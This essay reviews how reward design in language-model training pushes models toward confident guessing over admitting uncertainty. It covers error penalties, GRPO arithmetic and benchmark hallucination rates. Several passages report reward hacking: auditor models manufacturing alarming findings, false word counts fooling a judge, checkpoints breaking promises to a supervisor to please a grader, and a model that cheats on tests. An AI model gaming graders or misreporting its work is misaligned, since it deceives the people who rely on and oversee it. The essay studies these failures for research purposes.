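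The two views are compatible in the formal framework, because misspecification describes the reward and hacking describes what a model does with it. A guess with a 30% chance of being right sometimes gives the designers the correct answer they wanted, though they forgot to make the reward account for the harm of wrong answers, whereas a false word count gives them nothing they wanted. Guesses become more like the false word count as their chance of being right falls and more of the reward comes from sounding helpful.

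This difference affects which fix will work. If the grader detects wrong answers but doesn't penalize them, a larger L can make abstaining worthwhile. Raising L would have done little about the false word counts, because the judge didn't detect the failures it was supposed to penalize. A short program that counts words would have been a better fix.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a case that fits both views. Rosu and Wang trained language models as auditors to investigate other models for bad behavior. Two early rewards failed. One scored how alarming the findings were, and the other was a binary reward based on behavior the researchers had planted in the target model. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to "narrate conclusions" they hadn't established, which Rosu and Wang call reward hacking.

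Their remedy, however, was to change what they rewarded. A judge compared pairs of investigations, and half of the training cases had nothing planted in them, so any confident accusation in those cases was wrong. The score for avoiding false alarms then stayed above 99%, and they found that these harmless cases were necessary to keep false alarms low. Reporting that nothing was found is different from admitting uncertainty, but teaching a model to do either requires training cases in which making a claim is the wrong response.

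### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

An April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, places the fault in the step that turns many values into one score. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Let z stand for all the features that matter in a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The true objective depends on z, but training uses

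e = C(z),

where C is a compression that gives the same score to responses that differ in important ways. A valid proof and a fabricated argument with the same final answer may both earn 1. Binary grading does the same with abstentions and errors.

Compression is the first of three forces in the hypothesis. The second, optimization, pushes a model toward responses that score well but take less effort than doing the task properly. The third is co-adaptation, in which developers update the model and its evaluator together, which may leave both with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

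Wang and colleagues then sort hacks into four levels by what the model exploits:

- surface features, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user
- the reasoning behind an answer, which the model can skip or fabricate
- the evaluator, whose weaknesses the model can target
- the environment, including the tests and logs that the score depends on

They connect guessing with the second level because a checker that scores only final answers can't distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning. Confident wording chosen to please a reward model would belong to the first level, and the false word counts would belong to the third. The levels help describe hacks, but one reward could encourage guessing through several of them at once.

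The hypothesis explains why adding a truthfulness score may not solve the problem, because a weighted sum can still give an honest and a dishonest response the same total. It explains less convincingly why models guess in particular. A reward with a suitable error penalty is also a single number, yet it favors abstaining when the model is unsure. Even the true reward in the definition by Skalse and colleagues is a single number. A reward encourages guessing when it loses a distinction that matters or gives it the wrong weight. The survey also describes hacking as the inevitable consequence of optimizing a compressed objective, but the strict theorem shows only that gaps between proxy and purpose are nearly unavoidable, not that training will exploit each one.

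### Whether the habit spreads

A model that has learned only to guess at factual questions might behave well elsewhere, but one that has learned to look for whatever its grader rewards could misbehave in many kinds of task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking and define it by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A model can earn high rewards without reward-seeking, by learning suitable responses without ever representing a grader.

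To measure reward-seeking, researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers used documents because a statement in the prompt can look like a test. In one example, the prompt stated a conflict between the grader and the user, and GPT-5.5 treated this as an evaluation and wrote the code that the user preferred.

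The models were checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The absolute rates are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint keep its promise much more often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents had drawn attention to honesty in general.

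The trend also appeared in 14 coding tests of arbitrary style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preferences more. When the documents described conflicting preferences from two authorities other than the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so a general increase in suggestibility is a less likely explanation.

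In another experiment relevant to whether hacking spreads, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also cite work on inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that the hack is allowed. This partly prevents bad behavior from spreading, apparently because the rewarded behavior no longer conflicts with the instructions. If the same holds for guessing, rewarding guesses that the prompt asks for should harm a model's other behavior less than rewarding guesses that break an instruction to be truthful.

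The o3 result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its training differs from o3's, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it is evidence that such rewards don't automatically produce reward-seeking.

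More varied training may encourage models to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simpler model, helps to explain why. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training steps. If every task is of one kind, a trick specific to that kind can be practiced on all 10,000. With 100 equally common kinds, each specific trick gets only 100 steps, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, can still be practiced on all 10,000. In simulations with enough variety, reward-seeking became dominant even when it was rare at first, provided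 that it gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as direct skills did. *Physics of RL* cautions against taking the details too seriously, since the model sorts every response into two types and assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker.

A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of guessing. If most training tasks use binary grading, "always give an answer" works on nearly all of them without any reasoning about a grader. Guessing could then spread the way Soubki and colleagues describe, with traits associated with reward becoming more common. They also tracked three internal features of a model during mathematics training and found that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but not reliably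 with the size.

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues show that reward-seeking causes confident guessing. Breaking a promise to finish a program differs from inventing a date, and a framework for how traits spread can't identify which trait caused a given guess. Under binary grading, a model that seeks reward and a model that simply has a habit of answering would both guess.

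The document method could distinguish a reward-seeking model from one with a fixed habit of guessing. One copy of a model would learn that its grader deducts a point for wrong answers, and another copy would learn that its grader does not penalize them. A reward-seeker should abstain more in the first case, while a model with a fixed habit should guess equally often in both. If guessing depends on the grader, a model could look cautious on a test that penalizes errors but still guess in conversations where it expects no penalty.

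## Evidence from training experiments and current models

The scoring arithmetic predicts that a model trained with binary grading will stop admitting uncertainty. Experiments on small open models support this prediction for the correctness score, but there is much less evidence on the effect of adding other criteria.

### Refusals after training on mathematics

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics competition problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Every problem had an answer, and the only criterion for the reward was a correct answer.

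They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. If the integers start at 1, the erased number is 7. The altered question doesn't say where they start, so other numbers also fit. A model with the ordinary training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

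Training made all four models refuse less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions, though none had refused very often before. On a set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three models ended at 1% or less.

In a second round of training, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares how often the models refused unanswerable questions after this training and after the ordinary training.

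| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The change reduced accuracy on problems that do have answers. Most drops were between 0 and 5 percentage points, but the four models' accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

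A short calculation suggests why hard problems might suffer most. Suppose a share m of the training problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones. If its chance of solving an answerable problem is p, an attempt earns (1 − m)p on average and a refusal earns m. Refusing pays when

p < m/(1 − m).

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, refusing is the better choice whenever p is below about 11%. That threshold rises to 43% when 30% are unanswerable, and at 50% refusing is never worse than trying. A model that can partly recognize unanswerable problems has less reason to refuse the others, but the mixture still pushes it to refuse problems it would rarely solve.

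The 1.5-billion-parameter model had to be trained on data that was 30% unanswerable before it refused about 90% of the unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on answerable problems held up, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. Larger shares of unanswerable questions reduced accuracy for some of the other models. With half of the data unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

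Song and colleagues conclude from the good results on factual questions that the models, which had trained only on mathematics, had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The results are weak evidence for this, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and the answerable questions came from mathematics and related subjects. A model that had started refusing every factual question would have scored 100% on them.

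The training data also had flaws. The language model o3-mini made the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the alterations successful, so perhaps one in eight of these problems rewarded the model being trained for refusing something it could have answered, or for spotting a badly altered question.

### The same model with and without a penalty for errors

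*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary factual questions, which have answers that the model may not have learned, rather than unanswerable problems. It compared two rewards while keeping the model, the data and the training method the same. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. The ternary reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so its error penalty was L = 1 and its guessing threshold was 0.5. As in the mathematics study, the prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

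The experiments used GRPO, which compares each response with the others in its group. If a group of two contains an abstention and a wrong answer, the binary reward gives both −1, so neither becomes more or less likely. The ternary reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. GRPO converts these rewards to +1 and −1, which makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

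In the earlier group with four right answers, 11 wrong ones and one "I don't know", the binary reward pushes the abstention and each error down by the same 0.6. Under the ternary reward, the abstention gets about +0.5 and each error about −0.65. With 12 right answers and three wrong ones, the abstention would get −0.7. The abstention gains only when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which is the practical effect of a threshold of one half.

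Wei and colleagues say that any group containing a right answer discourages abstaining, which by this arithmetic is too broad. They did find that abstentions became rarer in such groups as training went on, perhaps because right answers were often in the majority there.

The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of questions. The model answered from memory, without looking anything up.

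| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |

The binary reward eliminated abstentions and produced the most accurate model, which would rank first on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy. Per 100 questions, the model trained with the ternary reward gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones than the binary model. It is therefore the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.13 of the credit for a right one. If the two models did about equally well on the questions that both answered, the binary model was right on only about 12% of the questions that it alone answered.

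The results were similar for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its error rate was 70.6% with the binary reward and 12.9% with the ternary one, though its accuracy fell more than the first model's, from 28.6% to 18.6%.

Binary training doesn't always increase errors. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, binary training reduced its errors from 54.1% to 47.7%, because the model became much better at finding the right answer. Abstentions still almost disappeared. In both studies, models stop abstaining, and whether total errors go up or down depends on how much better the model gets at answering correctly.

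The ternary reward appears to have taught the model to abstain when it didn't know the answer, rather than to abstain more on all questions. Wei and colleagues tested it on hard questions that almost no version of Llama answered correctly. The ternary model abstained on 84.5% of them, while the binary model got nearly all of them wrong. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, the ternary model abstained only 2.7% of the time and was slightly more accurate than before training (84.6% against 83.0%). Another method trained the model on examples that answer "I don't know" to any question the model had failed in all of 256 attempts, and the resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics.

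The researchers also tried rewarding abstention with +1 on questions the model had failed 256 times. Added to the binary reward, this cut errors from 47.7% to 38.3% when Llama had documents to consult. It did not help with the ternary reward, possibly because the list of unknown facts was made before training and the model had since changed. The gain under the binary reward resembles Song and colleagues' result with unanswerable math problems. In both cases, models kept abstaining as long as some training questions rewarded it.

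An error penalty also makes the quality of the checker more important. In most of the experiments, a language model judged whether an answer matched the reference. When Wei and colleagues replaced this judge with a simple rule, the ternary model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rule rejected right answers worded differently from the reference. If a checker recognizes a share q of right answers and L = 1, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2pq − 1. With q at 40%, even an answer the model is sure of has an expected reward of −0.2, so the model does better to abstain. A binary reward can't cause this problem, since abstaining never earns more than attempting an answer.

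### Tests that add something to correctness

The evidence so far concerns the correctness score. One experiment by Wei and colleagues comes close to testing a side reward for answering, although they present it as a check on their choice to give abstentions zero. They trained Llama with abstention rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Under GRPO, only reward differences within a group matter, so taking half a point from every abstention is the same as adding half a point to every answer, right or wrong. The three versions therefore correspond to D = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the formula (L − D)/(1 + L) gives their thresholds.

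| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent D | Predicted threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |

These figures are for a single set of questions, with documents to consult. They change in the direction the formula predicts. A side reward of 0.5 produced 7.5 more wrong answers per 100 questions and 1.1 more right ones, so about 13% of the extra answers were right. A model that judged its own chances perfectly would have added only answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right. Either the model judged its chances badly or the difference is partly noise between training runs.

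A fixed bonus is a simplified criterion. A real one has its own grader, which scores some answers higher than others. Only one experiment here adds such a criterion to an otherwise identical reward. In this variant, also from Wei and colleagues, a language model judged whether the reasoning gave precise information for answering the question, and half of that score was added to the ternary reward.

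Errors fell slightly, from 19.4% to 19.1%, and abstentions rose slightly, from 24.0% to 25.7%, although the extra term should have encouraged guessing a little. Before training, the judge approved of the reasoning behind 92% of right answers, 12% of wrong ones and none of the abstentions. At those rates, the extra term would add about 0.46 to the average reward for a right answer and 0.06 to that for a wrong one, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to about 0.39.

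This result is mild evidence against the idea that every second criterion will make a model guess more. Wrong answers gained very little from the added criterion because the judge of reasoning recognized most of them as flawed. The experiment provides little evidence about a helpfulness score that rates fluent wrong answers nearly as highly as fluent right ones.

The RLHF row in the earlier table doesn't supply the missing test, because its reward, which is learned from preferences, replaces the correctness reward instead of adding to it. The RLHF model gave slightly more wrong answers than the untrained one and many fewer right ones. It also abstained more often, 21.5% against 14.8%, which isn't what a strong preference for confident answers would produce. Wei and colleagues don't describe the reward model or the preferences behind it, so it is hard to know what the comparison tests.

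Comparing the binary and ternary rewards isolates the effect of the correctness term well, and comparing the three abstention rewards isolates the effect of a constant side reward. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the combination of criteria that OpenAI described. A developer could test that by training copies of one model with an error penalty, adding a standard helpfulness reward model at several weights, and counting abstentions on questions the model can't answer.

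### Other ways to lose abstentions

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the side effects of this training method, complicates this evidence. It counts the factual questions that different versions of a model left without a usable answer. The totals differ between rows because each family of models faced its own set of questions.

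| Family | Ordinary chat model | After supervised training on reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

In the two Qwen families, nearly all of the drop had already appeared after supervised training, in which a model imitates written examples and earns no reward. Reinforcement learning with a binary reward is therefore enough to suppress abstentions but isn't necessary. Tu and colleagues likewise say that these drawbacks are neither inevitable nor unique to training with verifiable rewards.

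The supervised models, however, were "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on responses R1 had written, and R1 had been trained by reinforcement learning with correctness rewards. If R1's responses rarely admitted ignorance, the supervised models could have learned this from them. A simpler possibility is that long worked solutions teach a model to always end with an answer. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations. The first column also includes responses from which no answer could be extracted for other reasons, so not every item in it is an "I don't know".

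The DeepSeek row also shows that a model can answer more questions without becoming more overconfident. R1 attempted far more questions than its predecessor V3, yet on the questions both attempted, it was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.32 instead of 0.50. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, that gap widened from 0.60 to 0.68.

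### Overconfidence from the training method

Even a reward that favors honesty can produce overconfidence if the training method distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

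In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO nevertheless drove the predictions to extremes. The model ended up predicting 99%, the highest figure available, for any event more likely than not, and 1% for any event less likely than not. Three alternatives, including GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation, learned nearly perfect probabilities from the same reward.

The team then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a trait of the cell. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the alternatives. When forced to answer yes or no, all versions were about equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

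A group of two predictions shows the cause. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model predicts 70% once and 90% once. When the event happens, the 90% prediction scores higher by 0.25. When it doesn't, the 70% prediction scores higher by 1.10. The second case is rarer, but its margin is large enough that the accurate 70% prediction scores higher on average. Dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation makes the two margins equal. Training then favors the 90% prediction, because it scores higher 70% of the time.

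This experiment tested stated probabilities, not abstentions, but the same arithmetic can weaken an error penalty. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on each of a set of similar questions, with L = 3. Guessing has an expected score of −0.6, so the model should abstain. Suppose also that in each group of 16 responses, eight give the same guess and eight say "I don't know". If the guess is right, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the guesses get a push of +1. If it is wrong, the rewards are −3 and 0, and the guesses get a push of −1. Training therefore discourages a wrong guess only as strongly as it encourages a right one. Because right guesses are more common here, training favors guessing. It does so whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, instead of above 75% as the penalty intended.

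In such groups the size of L makes no difference. It has some effect when a group contains both right and wrong guesses. The penalty in *TruthRL* implies a threshold of 0.5, so this distortion wouldn't have moved it, but a developer who raised L to make a model more cautious might see less change than expected.

The division can't explain in general why models stop abstaining, because Song and colleagues trained with PPO, one of the methods that Bereket and Leskovec found to be well calibrated, and refusals still collapsed. In that case, the problem was which responses were rewarded. The two problems can occur together, and fixing one would not fix the other.

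### How often current models guess

Small open models are convenient for experiments, but few people rely on them for facts. The most useful evidence on the leading commercial models comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. When Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent AI testing company, launched the test, it criticized grading that doesn't penalize errors, for much the same reason as Kalai and colleagues did.

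The test's hallucination rate, as defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Calculated from the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in 2025, it is 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

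The table lists rates from October and November 2026. They come from the same results page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The words in brackets are the effort settings, which control how long a model reasons.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Google | 4% |
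| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | 11% |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | OpenAI | 59% |

Although Astra's rate is 59%, a smaller share of its answers is wrong. It is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, so it has relatively few questions left to get wrong. The company also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the rate and the net score imply that Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, as with the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. If a right answer earns one point, Opus scores higher when a wrong answer loses less than about half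 a point, and Carbon scores higher when it loses more.

The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, though some will be honest mistakes, and it leaves out lucky guesses because they count as correct. The figures are best read as a rough measure of how willing a model is to answer when it is going to be wrong.

Even with those reservations, a spread from 4% to 59% is hard to square with the idea that guessing is built into the technology. Nor does less guessing always mean fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't comparable with that 51%, because the testers removed questions that had become too easy in between.)

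The best scores have risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models in the first round of testing had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. Less than a year later, Carbon scored 54 on the harder set of questions.

Other measures give very different numbers for the same model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, then changed it to 2% within hours. It also changed the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. The independent test put Astra at 51%. Both measures show a large improvement over the previous model, but a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

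The test can't explain the spread in hallucination rates, because the models differ in their knowledge, training data, effort settings and rewards, and it doesn't isolate any of these. The experiments on Llama do show that a reward could be responsible. By the same formula, the binary version of Llama has a hallucination rate of 100% and the ternary version about 30%. That gap is wider than the one between Astra and Argon, and it came from changing the value of one kind of response. But supervised examples can also change how often a model abstains, as they did in the Qwen models, so a company could get a low rate without changing its reward.

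AA-Omniscience, which penalizes errors, is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main ranking, so a company can now rise in a prominent ranking by getting its model to abstain. Google seems to have benefited, since Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains in that ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra took second place with a hallucination rate of 59%. The other eight tests also count toward the total, so a model that does well enough on them can still rank highly even if it guesses.

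## Changing the reward so that abstaining can pay

Small models abstained more after training with a ternary reward or with some unanswerable problems, but they also gave somewhat fewer right answers. Developers can also tell the model the penalty in advance, reward it for stating its confidence accurately, or give side rewards only for correct answers. Most of these changes also give the model a new way to earn reward without doing what the developer wanted.

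### Stating the penalty in the question

Benchmarks normally don't show a language model the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are questions that state how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. For an error penalty of L = 1, the added line could read "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1". A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

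Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They tested the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree, on four leading models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, the model had no reason to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead. The table shows average scores without and with the check.

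| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score, L = 0 stated | Score, L = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy, but a team that used open rubrics would still adopt it for all four models, with or without a penalty. The small gains at L = 0 come from choosing between two attempts, not from abstaining.

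Much of the benefit at L = 1 comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the question mentions it. With no rule in the question, the check removed about 19 of Gemini's errors and 10 of its right answers per 100 questions, so the check would raise its score under any penalty above about half a point. Stating the rule also helps because the model can adapt before anyone adds a check. Under a penalty of 1, mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's unchecked score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 became more accurate when the question said that errors carried no penalty, so it had been withholding some right answers.

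The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do, and that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. Benchmark designers could also use such questions to test whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, if they set a suitable penalty for each one. In a product, the developer could put the threshold in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but this would only work if the model followed it.

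### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Many models don't abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions with stated penalties for wrong answers, ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is more than about 91% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

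The researchers then decided for the models when to answer, by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. This raised the scores of all ten. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, the score for always abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash only improved from −0.78 to −0.46, because it stated high confidence in many wrong answers, so the threshold didn't filter them out.

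*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that the effect of a prompt's wording can easily be mistaken for a response to a penalty. It tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. The rate also fell slightly without the line.

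Moon also tested whether estimating confidence was the difficulty. The prompt gave the models a candidate answer, its probability of being correct and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0.

An open rubric can therefore reward a model that has learned to abstain whenever a prompt mentions abstaining, because abstaining scores well on hard questions with a high threshold. A tester can detect this habit by lowering the threshold and checking whether the model answers more questions. Moon recommends reporting this result, among other things.

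*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models it tested, even after controlling for a second measure of confidence. This is compatible with the results above, because a model may decline the questions it is least sure about and still use much the same confidence cut-off whatever the penalty.

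Training models to use a stated threshold has had limited success. According to Moon's review, reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt did not make one model's decisions sensitive to it. In another study, a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to the penalty, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well at high penalties. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with two thresholds, but the model didn't follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. When trained on four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. For now, choosing one penalty for each product looks more dependable than training one model to adapt to any penalty.

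### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could also answer every question, state how likely the answer is to be right, and leave the decision to someone else. Training it to do so requires a proper scoring rule, a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. If q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

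(q − a)²,

and lower is better. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this score from the usual reward for correctness:

reward = a − (q − a)².

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it claims 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. In general, a model that states its true chance of being right, p, earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

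The reward alone doesn't make abstaining the best-scoring choice. A checker would mark "I don't know" as wrong, so with a stated confidence of zero it scores 0. That is better than the confident guess, which scores −0.27, but slightly worse than the guess honestly labeled as 30% likely. Abstaining happens later, when a product withholds every answer below a set confidence level. The same model could then serve a medical product with a 90% cut-off and a quiz game with none.

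Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this kind of reward is equivalent to scoring a model on many exams at once, each with its own guessing threshold t. Every exam gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a blank, and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Stating 30% confidence amounts to answering in the exams with thresholds below 0.3 and leaving the others blank. Damani and colleagues' reward gives an exam with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so lenient exams count for more than strict ones.

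Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. The table compares the resulting model with one from ordinary training, which rewards correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

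| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Accuracy barely fell, and confidence became more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. After ordinary training, a right HotpotQA answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 50% of random pairings, no better than chance. After training with the Brier score, it did so in 69%, so a strict cut-off would still withhold many right answers.

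Calibration was much worse on the other tasks than on HotpotQA, though better than under ordinary training. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* points out that a model that gives 95% confidence but is right half the time can do more harm than one that is simply wrong, because users have no reason to seek a second opinion.

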